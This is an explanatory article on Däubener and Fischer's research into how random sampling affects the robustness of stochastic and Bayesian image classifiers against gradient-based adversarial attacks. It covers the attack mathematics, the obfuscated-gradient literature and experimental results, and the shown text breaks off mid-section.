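# Asja Fischer and Sina Däubener on the adversarial robustness of stochastic neural networks

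## Stochastic networks, gradient attacks and misleading robustness

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to see. A stochastic neural network draws random numbers each time it makes a prediction, for instance by sampling its weights, and averages its output over several draws. In many published tests, such networks have withstood attacks that defeat ordinary ones, but researchers have disagreed about how much of that resistance is real.

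Sina Däubener and Asja Fischer worked on this problem at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. Fischer has headed the machine learning chair there since 2019, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Asja Fischer* page. Däubener, a mathematician by training, was a doctoral student at the chair when CASA, the university's security research cluster, profiled her in *Women in IT Security*. In *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification* (2020), Däubener and Fischer compared two ways of training a network with random weights and attacked the resulting networks. They then looked for a way to attack such networks with less computation, working with two Bochum colleagues on *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020). The main paper, *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic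 Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022), derives a geometric condition under which an attack fails.

### Attacks as optimisation

Take a classifier $f$ that outputs one score per class, an input $x$ that it classifies correctly, and the true label $y$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\text{maximise } \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \eta .$$

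Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss function, which grows as the prediction gets worse, and $\eta$ is the perturbation strength. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation. Bounding the $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to each pixel, while bounding the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A common loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. Another is the negative margin loss, $-(f_y - \max_{c\neq y} f_c)$. The expression in brackets is the prediction margin, the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival. The attack succeeds when this margin falls below zero.

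Neural networks are too complicated for anyone to solve this problem exactly, so attackers follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did so in a single step. Near $x$ the loss is roughly $\mathcal{L}(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$. If every pixel may move by at most $\eta$, this expression is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the loss. That gives the fast gradient sign method:

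$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big).$$

Under an $\ell_2$ limit the best step runs along the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\|_2}.$$

The survey by Akhtar and Mian (2018), *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, lists this version as the "Fast Gradient $L_2$" method. Later work often drops the word "sign" and uses the name "fast gradient method" for either norm.

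One step can do so much damage because tiny changes add up across many pixels. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the sign step shifts the output by $\eta m n$, although no input changes by more than $\eta$. The approximation is exact for a linear model. A logistic regression that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with an error of 1.6% misclassified 99% of them after a sign step of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

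Deep networks are only roughly linear, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and computes the gradient again after each one. This is projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{t}),y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back into the permitted region around $x$ whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for an image lay close together, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find anything much worse for the network. They also trained networks on the images that the attack produced, a defence known as adversarial training. Their networks were deterministic, so an attacker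 who computed the gradient twice at the same point got the same vector twice.

### Stochastic classifiers

Däubener and Fischer define a stochastic classifier as a function $f(x,\Theta)$ of the input and a random vector $\Theta$ with distribution $p(\Theta)$. Its prediction is the expected value $\mathbb{E}_\Theta[f(x,\Theta)]$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest expected score. In practice nobody can compute that expectation, so the network makes $S$ random draws, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_S$, and averages the outputs they produce. This average is its Monte Carlo prediction:

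$$\bar{f}(x) = \frac{f(x,\theta_1) + f(x,\theta_2) + \dots + f(x,\theta_S)}{S}.$$

The definition leaves open where the randomness enters. In a Bayesian neural network it enters through the weights. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ over the weights and uses the training data to turn it into a posterior. The exact posterior involves an integral over all the weights, which is out of reach for a network of any size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, often an independent Gaussian for every weight, and adjusts $q$ to maximise the evidence lower bound,

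$$\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big].$$

The first term rewards fit to the data. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises a $q$ that strays far from the prior. At prediction time the network samples whole sets of weights from $q$ and averages their outputs. (The infinite mixture of the 2020 paper is the same network with the logarithm and the expectation in the first term exchanged.)

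Monte Carlo dropout adds randomness with less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, each pass through the network uses a different selection, and averaging over passes gives a stochastic prediction. A third option is to add Gaussian noise to each input image without changing the network.

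Randomised smoothing also uses noisy inputs, but to certify a radius around $x$ within which no perturbation changes the prediction. The version by Lécuyer and colleagues averages the network's outputs over the noise and so fits the definition above. Cohen and colleagues instead predict the class that the network outputs most often across noisy copies of the input. Their version falls outside the definition, though Däubener and Fischer expect their own results to apply to it too.

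### Why the attacker's gradient is random

An attacker who wants the gradient of a stochastic classifier has to draw samples too. The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights (or their distribution) and the distribution of the random numbers, but not the numbers the network will draw when it classifies the altered image. The attacker therefore computes $\delta$ from one set of draws, the attack samples, and the network classifies $x+\delta$ with another, the inference samples. The gradient changes if the attacker repeats the calculation with new attack samples.

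This weakens the attack more when the gradient's spread is large relative to its mean. Suppose a pixel's gradient follows a Gaussian with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. With a single draw, the sign method pushes that pixel the wrong way about 46% of the time. Averaging over 100 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 and the error rate to about 16%.

There is more than one way to average, however. In the 2022 paper the attacker averages the predictions first and then differentiates the loss of that average:

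$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} f(x,\theta_s),\,y\Big).$$

The alternative is to differentiate the loss of each draw separately and average the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\theta_s),\,y\big).$$

The two formulas agree when there is only one draw. With several draws, they agree whenever the loss is linear in the network's output, as the margin loss is for a fixed rival class. The cross-entropy is not linear, so the formulas can differ. Write $p_s$ for the probability that draw $s$ gives to the true class. The first formula then equals $-\sum_s \nabla p_s / \sum_s p_s$, which weights all draws equally, and the second equals $-\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \nabla p_s / p_s$, which gives more weight to draws with a small $p_s$. With two draws at 0.9 and 0.1, the second formula gives the 0.1 draw nine times the weight of the other, even though that draw already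 favours a wrong answer. Only the first formula is the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction, which is the prediction the network uses.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 several research groups had proposed randomness as a defence and reported high accuracy under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. They were concerned with gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients although harmful inputs still exist. They used the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the design of the defence makes this inevitable. Some defences contained operations with no derivative, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Randomised defences had a usable gradient,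 but a single random draw gave a poor estimate of it. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six completely and one partially.

They used expectation over transformation against the randomised defences. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) had invented the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The attacker optimises the expected output over the random transformations $t$. Since $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))]$, the attacker can draw some transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each, and follow the average.

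One of the defences, by Xie and colleagues, resized each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at a random position before classifying it. Its designers had tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one, and accuracy fell to 0.0% at an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation strength of 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. A second defence, stochastic activation pruning, switched off units at random, and its designers had tried only single-step attacks on it. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws per step and fixed a numerical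 instability in it, which reduced accuracy to 9% at a strength of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They did not know either network's random draws in advance.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
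- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger permitted perturbation does not raise the success rate.

They warned that the list may not catch every case. It also works only if the defenders run the comparisons, and defenders who test only against one-step attacks cannot detect the first sign.

### The Adv-BNN dispute

The same issue soon came up for Bayesian networks. In *Adv-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) combined a Bayesian neural network with adversarial training. They reported a 14% gain in accuracy over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at a perturbation strength of 0.035. They knew of the work on obfuscated gradients and had adapted their attack, projected gradient descent, to draw new weights at every step. They reasoned that the random errors would average out over many steps, much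 as they do when a network trains on small random batches of data.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, doubted that they did. The gradient from one draw of the weights can point in an unrepresentative direction, which the attack then follows. Zimmermann instead averaged the loss gradients of several draws before each step. The test used the model released by Liu and colleagues and STL-10, another photograph collection, with 150 attack steps and 40 inference samples. For comparison, Zimmermann retuned a non-Bayesian network with adversarial training until it beat their reported baseline. A third network was an Adv-BNN trained on examples from the averaged attack.

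| Network | Unattacked | One draw per step, strength 0.035 | Averaged, 0.035 | One draw per step, 0.07 | Averaged, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Bayesian, adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

(The dashes are there because the non-Bayesian network has no randomness to average over.) Under the original attack, Adv-BNN led the non-Bayesian network by 7 points at the smaller strength and about 10 at the larger. Under the averaged attack, it trailed by 0.3 and 2.2 points. Running either attack for more than 150 steps did not make it stronger, so extra single-draw steps could not replace averaging within each step. The third network kept a small lead, but Zimmermann conceded that the choice of training settings might explain it.

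The comment is two pages long and covers one dataset, because problems in the published code ruled out the others. It gives neither error bars nor the number of draws used in the averaged attack. Its results are enough to refute the claimed advantage on STL-10, but they cannot establish whether Bayesian networks in general have one.

By the time Däubener and Fischer took up the subject, Zimmermann had pointed out that high accuracy under attack can come from the network or from a flaw in the attack, and that accuracy alone does not show which. Däubener and colleagues wrote in 2020 of an "inherent gradient masking effect" in Bayesian networks. In their 2022 paper, Däubener and Fischer call it well known that more attack samples make a stronger attack.

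## The geometric condition under which an attack fails

In the 2022 paper, Däubener and Fischer compute a single perturbation $\delta$ from the attack samples and ask when the network still classifies $x+\delta$ correctly with its inference samples.

### Linear scores

Fix both sets of draws and suppose that the network classifies the unaltered $x$ correctly with either. Write $f^{\mathcal I}$ for the average over the inference samples. Its prediction margin over a rival class $c$ is

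$$m_c(x) = f^{\mathcal I}_y(x) - f^{\mathcal I}_c(x).$$

The attack fails if this margin is still positive at $x+\delta$ for every rival.

Theorem 4.1 assumes that each class score is a linear function of the input. The margin is then linear too, so $m_c(x+\delta) = m_c(x) + \langle\nabla m_c(x),\delta\rangle$. It falls fastest in the direction $-\nabla m_c(x)$. Let $\alpha_c$ be the attack angle, the angle between that direction and $\delta$. An inner product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, which gives

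$$m_c(x+\delta) = m_c(x) - \|\nabla m_c(x)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\alpha_c .$$

If the cosine is zero or negative, the margin does not shrink, and class $c$ never overtakes the correct class however long the perturbation is. If the cosine is positive, the margin stays above zero exactly when

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m_c(x)}{\|\nabla m_c(x)\|_2\,\cos\alpha_c}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance from $x$ to the boundary with class $c$, measured along the attacker's direction. The attack fails if and only if $\delta$ is shorter than this distance for every rival class $c$.

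If the margin and the gradient norm are both 1, an attack of length 1.5 fails at a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60°) because the boundary is 2 away. It succeeds at a cosine of 0.8 (about 37°), where the boundary is 1.25 away.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker found $\delta$, so the condition holds for any vector, including plain noise. The random draws matter because they tilt $\delta$ away from the best direction. Däubener and Fischer note that the cosine reaches 1 only if the attacker uses the margin loss and the attack and inference networks are identical. Separate finite samples almost never produce identical networks, and Däubener and Fischer regard the resulting gap as the robustness advantage of randomness.

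### Curved scores

Theorem 4.2 replaces linearity with a limit on curvature. A score is $L$-smooth if its gradients at any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs, so a linear score has $L=0$. The definition comes from *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021).

On the way from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the gradient of an $L$-smooth function drifts from its starting value by at most $L$ times the distance covered. Summed over the whole path, the drift puts the linear approximation wrong by at most $\frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$. Däubener and Fischer subtract this error from the linear formula and conclude that the attack fails if, for every rival,

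$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m_c(x)}{\|\nabla m_c(x)\|_2\cos\alpha_c + \frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2}.$$

When the denominator is zero or negative, they set the distance to infinity.

The term $\frac{L}{2}$ should probably be $L$. (This observation is original to this reference.) The proof applies the constant $L$ to the margin, which is a difference of two scores. If the gradients of the two scores change in opposite directions, their difference can change at a rate of $2L$, and Yang and colleagues use $2L$ at the same step of their proof.

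A small example confirms it. Let the input be a single number, with scores $f_y = 1 - 0.1x - x^2/2$ and $f_c = x^2/2$, both of which have $L=1$. For an attack of length 1.2 from $x=0$, the printed formula gives a distance of $1/(0.1+0.6)\approx 1.43$, so the attack should fail. But the margin at 1.2 is $1-0.12-1.44=-0.56$, so the attack succeeds. With the corrected term the distance is 0.77, which is less than 1.2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. The correction loosens the bound but doesn't change the rest of the argument.

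Even the corrected condition is sufficient but not necessary. Däubener and Fischer note that a long perturbation can pass through the region of a rival class and end in another region of the correct class. The bound also assumes worst-case curvature everywhere, even where the network is nearly flat.

For ordinary networks, $L$ is large or unknown. Yang and colleagues proved that averaging class probabilities over Gaussian input noise of variance $\sigma^2$ reduces $L$ to at most $2/\sigma^2$. Däubener and Fischer used a variance of 0.1, which gives $L\le 20$. Since a margin between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, the corrected condition at an attack angle of 90° can then guarantee failure only for attacks of length up to $\sqrt{1/20}\approx 0.22$. This maximum length is shorter at smaller angles.

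### One attack or every attack

Both theorems concern a single given perturbation, whereas a certificate, as defined in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), guarantees that no adversarial example exists within a region. In Cohen and colleagues' version of randomised smoothing, the region is a ball of radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the class the network predicts most often on noisy copies of the input, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is about 0.64.

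With the cosine set to 1, the corrected Theorem 4.2 becomes a certificate of this kind. Every perturbation of length up to $r$ fails if $m_c(x) \ge r\,(\|\nabla m_c(x)\|_2 + Lr)$ for each rival $c$, which is the condition Yang and colleagues derived for a single network. In the linear example above, the certified radius is 1, while the attack at 60° needs a length of 2.

Däubener and Fischer stress that a gradient attack may therefore fail well outside a certified ball. But the extra distance applies only to that attack, and an attacker who finds a better direction needs a smaller perturbation. Evaluating the condition requires knowing both $\delta$ and the inference samples, so it can explain why an attack failed but cannot guarantee in advance that the next one will fail.

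### Margin, gradient norm and angle

According to the formula, an attack must cover a greater distance when the margin is larger, the gradient norm is smaller or the attack angle is wider. In practice both sets of draws change from one attempt to the next, so the robustness of a stochastic network at $x$ is the probability that this distance exceeds $\|\delta\|_2$ for every rival class. Däubener and Fischer have no closed formula for this probability and instead study what increases the distance.

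The margin and the gradient norm also matter for deterministic networks, whereas Däubener and Fischer describe the angle as unique to stochastic ones. This holds for a single $\ell_2$ step on the margin loss, but the sign method creates an angle between the attack and the gradient even without randomness. If the entries of a gradient are Gaussian with mean zero, the cosine between the gradient and its vector of signs is about 0.80 in high dimensions. Measured angles are therefore comparable only between attacks of the same kind.

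To study the angle, they treat the gradient as a random vector. Each draw of the network gives one value of $-\nabla m_c(x)$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. By the central limit theorem, an average over $S$ draws approximately follows a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma/S$. For a one-step attack on the margin loss, $\delta$ points along the average over the $S_A$ attack samples, and the inference network's gradient is the average over the $S_I$ inference samples. The attack angle is thus the angle between two independent Gaussian vectors with the same mean.

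If the mean is zero and the variance is equal in all directions, two such vectors are almost always close to perpendicular in high dimensions. For the general case, Däubener and Fischer conjecture that the expected angle grows with the variance and shrinks as the mean gets longer. They checked this by simulation in 1,000 dimensions. They drew the entries of the mean and the variances uniformly between 0 and $t$, raised $t$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.2, and estimated each expected angle from 10,000 pairs of vectors. The angles were widest when the mean was short and the variances were large.

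An approximation that the paper does not use leads to the same result. Let $v$ be the total variance, the sum of the variances of all the gradient's entries. If $v$ is spread over many directions, the squared length of an average over $S$ draws is close to $\|\mu\|^2 + v/S$, and the inner product of two independent averages is close to $\|\mu\|^2$. Hence

$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+v/S_A}\;\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+v/S_I}}.$$

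The formula supports the direction of the conjecture but not the strict proportionality in the paper's wording, because the angle depends on the ratio $v/\|\mu\|^2$ and levels off at 90°.

### How the number of samples matters

More attack samples shrink $v/S_A$, which narrows the angle and shortens the distance to the boundary. This is the paper's explanation for the known finding that averaging over more draws makes an attack stronger.

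More inference samples narrow the angle too, so one might expect them to make the network easier to fool. Däubener and Fischer show that a second effect offsets the first. The denominator of the distance is the gradient norm times the cosine, which is just the inner product of the inference network's gradient with the attacker's unit vector. The two are independent, so the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla m_c\|_2\cos\alpha_c\big] = \Big\langle \mu,\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big]\Big\rangle ,$$

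and the number of inference samples does not appear in it. Averaging cancels noise in the gradient, which makes the gradient shorter at the same rate as it brings it into line with the attack. Suppose that $\mu$ has length 1, that $v$ is 100 and that the attacker knows $\mu$ exactly. With one inference sample the gradient norm is about 10 and the cosine about 0.1. With 100 samples they are about 1.4 and 0.71. The product is 1 both times.

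Under the approximation, the expected denominator is $\|\mu\|^2/\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+v/S_A}$. Dividing the margin $m$ by it gives a typical attack length needed:

$$\text{length needed} \approx \frac{m\,\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+v/S_A}}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

A larger gradient variance and a shorter mean gradient both increase this length, which agrees with the paper's claim about what makes a stochastic network robust. But the variance is first divided by the number of attack samples.

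### Can enough attack samples cancel the randomness?

Däubener and Fischer argue that sampling can reduce the advantage of randomness but cannot fully counterbalance it. Even with infinitely many attack samples, the inference network's gradient is still random, so the expected angle stays above zero.

The following example, calculated for this report, tests that conclusion. The mean gradient has length 1, the total variance is 100, the margin is 1 and the network uses 100 inference samples. The calculation assumes linear scores, a single rival class, independent draws, variance spread over many directions, the same margin for every set of inference samples, and one $\ell_2$ step on the margin loss.

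| Attack samples | Cosine of the attack angle | Attack length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 1 |

The cosine never exceeds 0.71, so the angle is never below 45°. Yet the perturbation length needed for the attack to succeed falls to 1, the distance to the boundary for the averaged network, which is a deterministic classifier with margin 1 and gradient $\mu$. Randomness therefore gives no lasting protection here compared with that classifier.

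The cosine is misleading because it compares the attacker with someone who knows the inference samples. The inference network's gradient has a length of about 1.4, so someone who knew it could succeed with a perturbation of 0.71. The real attacker needs a perturbation 1.4 times as large, which only offsets the extra fragility that the noise created. So in the linear model, a cosine below one does not by itself show a lasting advantage.

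Results still vary by chance between draws. Suppose that the variance is spread evenly over 1,000 directions and the attacker follows $\mu$ exactly. With 100 inference samples, a perturbation of length 1.05 succeeds about 93% of the time and one of length 0.95 about 5%. With a single inference sample, these rates are 56% and 43%. The noise causes some attacks just beyond the boundary to fail and some just short of it to succeed. The cancellation for inference samples therefore holds for the average denominator, but not for every individual attack.

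Training with randomness can also give a lasting benefit if it shrinks the mean gradient relative to the margin, because inputs then lie further from the averaged network's decision boundary. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) analyses the extreme case, in which the expected gradient of an idealised Bayesian network vanishes.

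### Two earlier defences

Däubener and Fischer use their analysis to explain why two earlier training methods worked. Both methods penalise a stochastic network when its gradients are similar from one random draw to the next.

In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to make a Bayesian neural network depend on all pixels about equally. They scaled the gradient for each draw of the weights to a unit vector $u$ and penalised the squared length of its mean, $\|\mathbb{E}[u]\|^2$. The total variance of a unit vector is exactly $1-\|\mathbb{E}[u]\|^2$, so shortening the mean raises the variance. A second penalty evened out the variance across pixels, and a third discouraged gradients that concentrate on a few pixels.

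Bender and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at an $\ell_\infty$ strength of 0.3. Accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 0.9% for a plain Bayesian network to 95.8% with all three penalties. Against adversarial examples from an outside source, it rose only from 56.4% to 59.8%. Almost the whole gain depended on the attacker following the network's own gradients, and the attack averaged over just ten draws. One would expect this if the penalties mainly increased the variance. They also suspected gradient obfuscation.

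On CIFAR-10 the outside examples were less effective than the gradient attack, so that warning sign was absent. But the penalty on the mean, used alone, raised accuracy there only from 5.6% to 6.1%, which the geometric account does not explain.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) showed in *GradDiv* that, for a small step, the expected loss rises fastest along the mean gradient. The rise is at most the product of the step size, the largest gradient length and the mean resultant length, which is the length of the average unit gradient. This bound applies to every direction, so to first order it also limits an attacker with unlimited samples. Their penalties scatter the gradients to reduce the mean resultant length.

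They added the penalties to Adv-BNN, the adversarially trained Bayesian network that Zimmermann had criticised. On one MNIST image, the mean resultant length fell from 0.64 to 0.15. If all gradients had equal length, $v/\|\mu\|^2$ would have risen from about 1.4 to 43. By the formula above, a one-step attack with 20 draws would then have to be 1.04 times its limiting length against the original network and 1.8 times against the new one. As Däubener and Fischer conclude from their analysis, the same number of attack samples can therefore be enough for one network and too few for another.

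Lee and colleagues also varied the draws in their attacks. On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ strength of 8/255, they measured these accuracies under projected gradient descent:

| Network | One fixed draw | New draw each step | Ten draws each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, adversarial training | 37.4% | – | – |
| Parametric noise injection | 44.1% | 37.6% | 35.6% |
| Adv-BNN | 66.3% | 50.3% | 43.4% |
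| Adv-BNN with gradient penalty | 75.7% | 59.2% | 45.9% |

The benefit of the penalty shrank from 9.4 points against a fixed draw to 2.5 against ten draws, as expected if most of it came from variance. On MNIST, at a strength of 0.36, the benefit fell only from 40 points against five draws per step to 38 against twenty, which fits a shorter mean gradient.

Parametric noise injection, by He and colleagues, adds trainable noise to a network's weights or layer inputs. They found that as the attack took more steps, the method's accuracy levelled off above that of a deterministic network. Däubener and Fischer suggest that the randomness left at inference might be the reason. When Lee and colleagues tested the method, it went from almost 7 points more accurate than the deterministic network to almost 2 points less accurate once the attacker averaged ten draws per step. Both versions of Adv-BNN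 stayed more accurate than the deterministic network, but ten draws may still be too few to show how much of their lead would last.

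## What the experiments of 2020 and 2022 measured

Two years before publishing the geometric analysis, Däubener and Fischer compared a Bayesian neural network with an infinite mixture of the same architecture, mainly to find out whether a network's outputs show when its predictions are uncertain. They also ran adversarial attacks on both networks.

### Two training objectives

Both objectives include the Kullback-Leibler penalty, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. They differ in the term that rewards fit to the data. For a single training example, these terms are

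$$\text{Bayesian: } \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{infinite mixture: } \log \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big].$$

If two draws of the weights both give the true class a probability of 0.5, the Bayesian term and the infinite mixture's term both equal $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If the draws give 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the average is still 0.5 and the infinite mixture's term does not change, but the Bayesian term drops to about $-1.20$. Bayesian training therefore favors good predictions from every draw, while infinite mixture training allows a bad draw if others compensate for it. Däubener and Fischer expected the infinite mixture's predictions to vary more from draw to draw for this reason, and found this in their experiments.

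The two formulas are the same if training uses only one draw per step, so Däubener and Fischer used five. Training with one draw is common, and Däubener, Damm and Fischer (2025) point out in *ELBO, regularized maximum likelihood, and their common one-sample approximation* that it can count as either method. They again found that the infinite mixture's objective increases both prediction variance and adversarial robustness.

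### Attacks on the infinite mixture

The 2020 networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and Gaussian distributions over their weights. Däubener and Fischer trained each kind of network ten times on MNIST and ten times on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With $\lambda=1$, the Bayesian network and the infinite mixture were about equally accurate on unaltered images, at 97.4% and 97.3% on MNIST and 85.4% and 86.0% on Fashion-MNIST.

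Under projected gradient descent with one attack sample, they were far apart. In one training run, an attack of strength 0.25 left the Bayesian network misclassifying 9,042 of the 10,000 MNIST test images and the infinite mixture 4,818. On Fashion-MNIST the counts were 9,092 and 7,477. (The paper does not say which norm the attack used.)

Däubener and Fischer then repeated the attack with 5 and 100 samples. Both networks lost accuracy, and the infinite mixture kept a smaller lead. They concluded that noisier gradients might be the main reason its lead was large when the attack used one sample.

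Lowering the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1 raised accuracy on unaltered images to about 98% on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, but made the predictions less varied and the networks easier to attack. Changing the variance of the prior hardly affected robustness.

For comparison, they attacked a deterministic network with the same layers. Even against the stronger attacks, the two random networks had a higher average accuracy up to an attack strength of about 0.2. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) describes many published claims that Bayesian networks resist gradient attacks better than deterministic ones, and those claims rest on this kind of comparison. But the deterministic network was trained only in the ordinary way, with weight decay to keep the weights small, so the remaining advantage could come from training with random weights rather than from the random draws at prediction time.

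A dropout network and an ensemble of five separately trained networks also average over different networks, but both were less robust under attack than the infinite mixture. Both were more accurate than it on unaltered images, with the ensemble reaching 98.5% on MNIST and 90.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

Däubener and Fischer also tested whether uncertainty could be used to detect attacks. They scored each network by the probability that it was more uncertain about an adversarial example than about an ordinary test image, where guessing would score 0.5. With uncertainty measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction, the infinite mixture scored 0.74 on MNIST and the Bayesian network 0.70. On Fashion-MNIST the scores were 0.54 and 0.35, so the Bayesian network was usually more certain about the altered images than about the real ones. The attacks used a single sample and were not designed to avoid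 detection.

Däubener and Fischer called their conclusions preliminary because they had tested one architecture on two simple datasets.

### Attacking through the mean weights

Drawing many attack samples takes time. An attacker who needs one adversarial example may not care, but a defender comparing dozens of networks does. Däubener and colleagues therefore proposed a shortcut called MEAN. It sets every weight to its posterior mean, computes the perturbation on the resulting deterministic network, and uses that perturbation against the Bayesian network:

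$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x,\mathbb{E}[\theta]),y)\big).$$

A network with average weights does not give the average of the networks' outputs, because outputs are not linear in the weights. MEAN replaces a noisy gradient estimate with one that has no noise but may be systematically wrong. On MNIST, about 70% of the entries in MEAN's gradient had the same sign as the corresponding entries in a gradient averaged over 100 posterior samples. Gradients averaged over 1, 5 or 10 samples matched those signs less often.

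The small convolutional networks used in the tests correctly classified 95.6% of unaltered MNIST images and 72.0% of Fashion-MNIST images. Däubener and colleagues attacked 1,000 images at strengths from 0.05 to 0.25, used 50 inference samples and repeated everything 20 times. On MNIST, MEAN's single step was about as strong as a sign step averaged over five posterior samples, and it took 88 ms per batch instead of 366 ms. On Fashion-MNIST, it was about as strong as a sign step averaged over seven samples, and it took 107 ms instead of 700 ms.

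MEAN was also a stronger attack than ten steps of projected gradient descent with one new sample per step. With two samples per step, projected gradient descent was stronger than MEAN on MNIST and equally strong on Fashion-MNIST, but took about 17 and 20 times as long, respectively.

Iterating MEAN made it less effective because the attack overfitted to the mean network, finding perturbations that worked there but transferred poorly to the Bayesian network. An iterated attack with new samples uses a different network at every step, and Däubener and colleagues suggest that this gives it a good approximation of the average gradient.

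They also used MEAN for adversarial training, replacing each training batch with adversarial examples with a probability of 30%. The training times were:

| Attack used in training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| MEAN | 134 s | 336 s |
| One step, 1 sample | 133 s | 341 s |
| One step, 10 samples | 208 s | 624 s |
| Iterated, 2 samples per step | 304 s | 958 s |
| Iterated, 5 samples per step | 592 s | 1,871 s |
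| Iterated, 10 samples per step | 1,067 s | 3,549 s |

The paper's appendix gives 642 s instead of 624 s. Only training with five or ten samples per iterated step consistently produced more robust networks than MEAN. Däubener and colleagues recommend using MEAN to compare designs early on, and training the final network with the strongest attack that the available computing power allows.

### The networks and attacks of 2022

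For the main paper, Däubener and Fischer tested three pairs of networks. The networks in each pair had the same architecture, but one network's predictions varied more than the other's.

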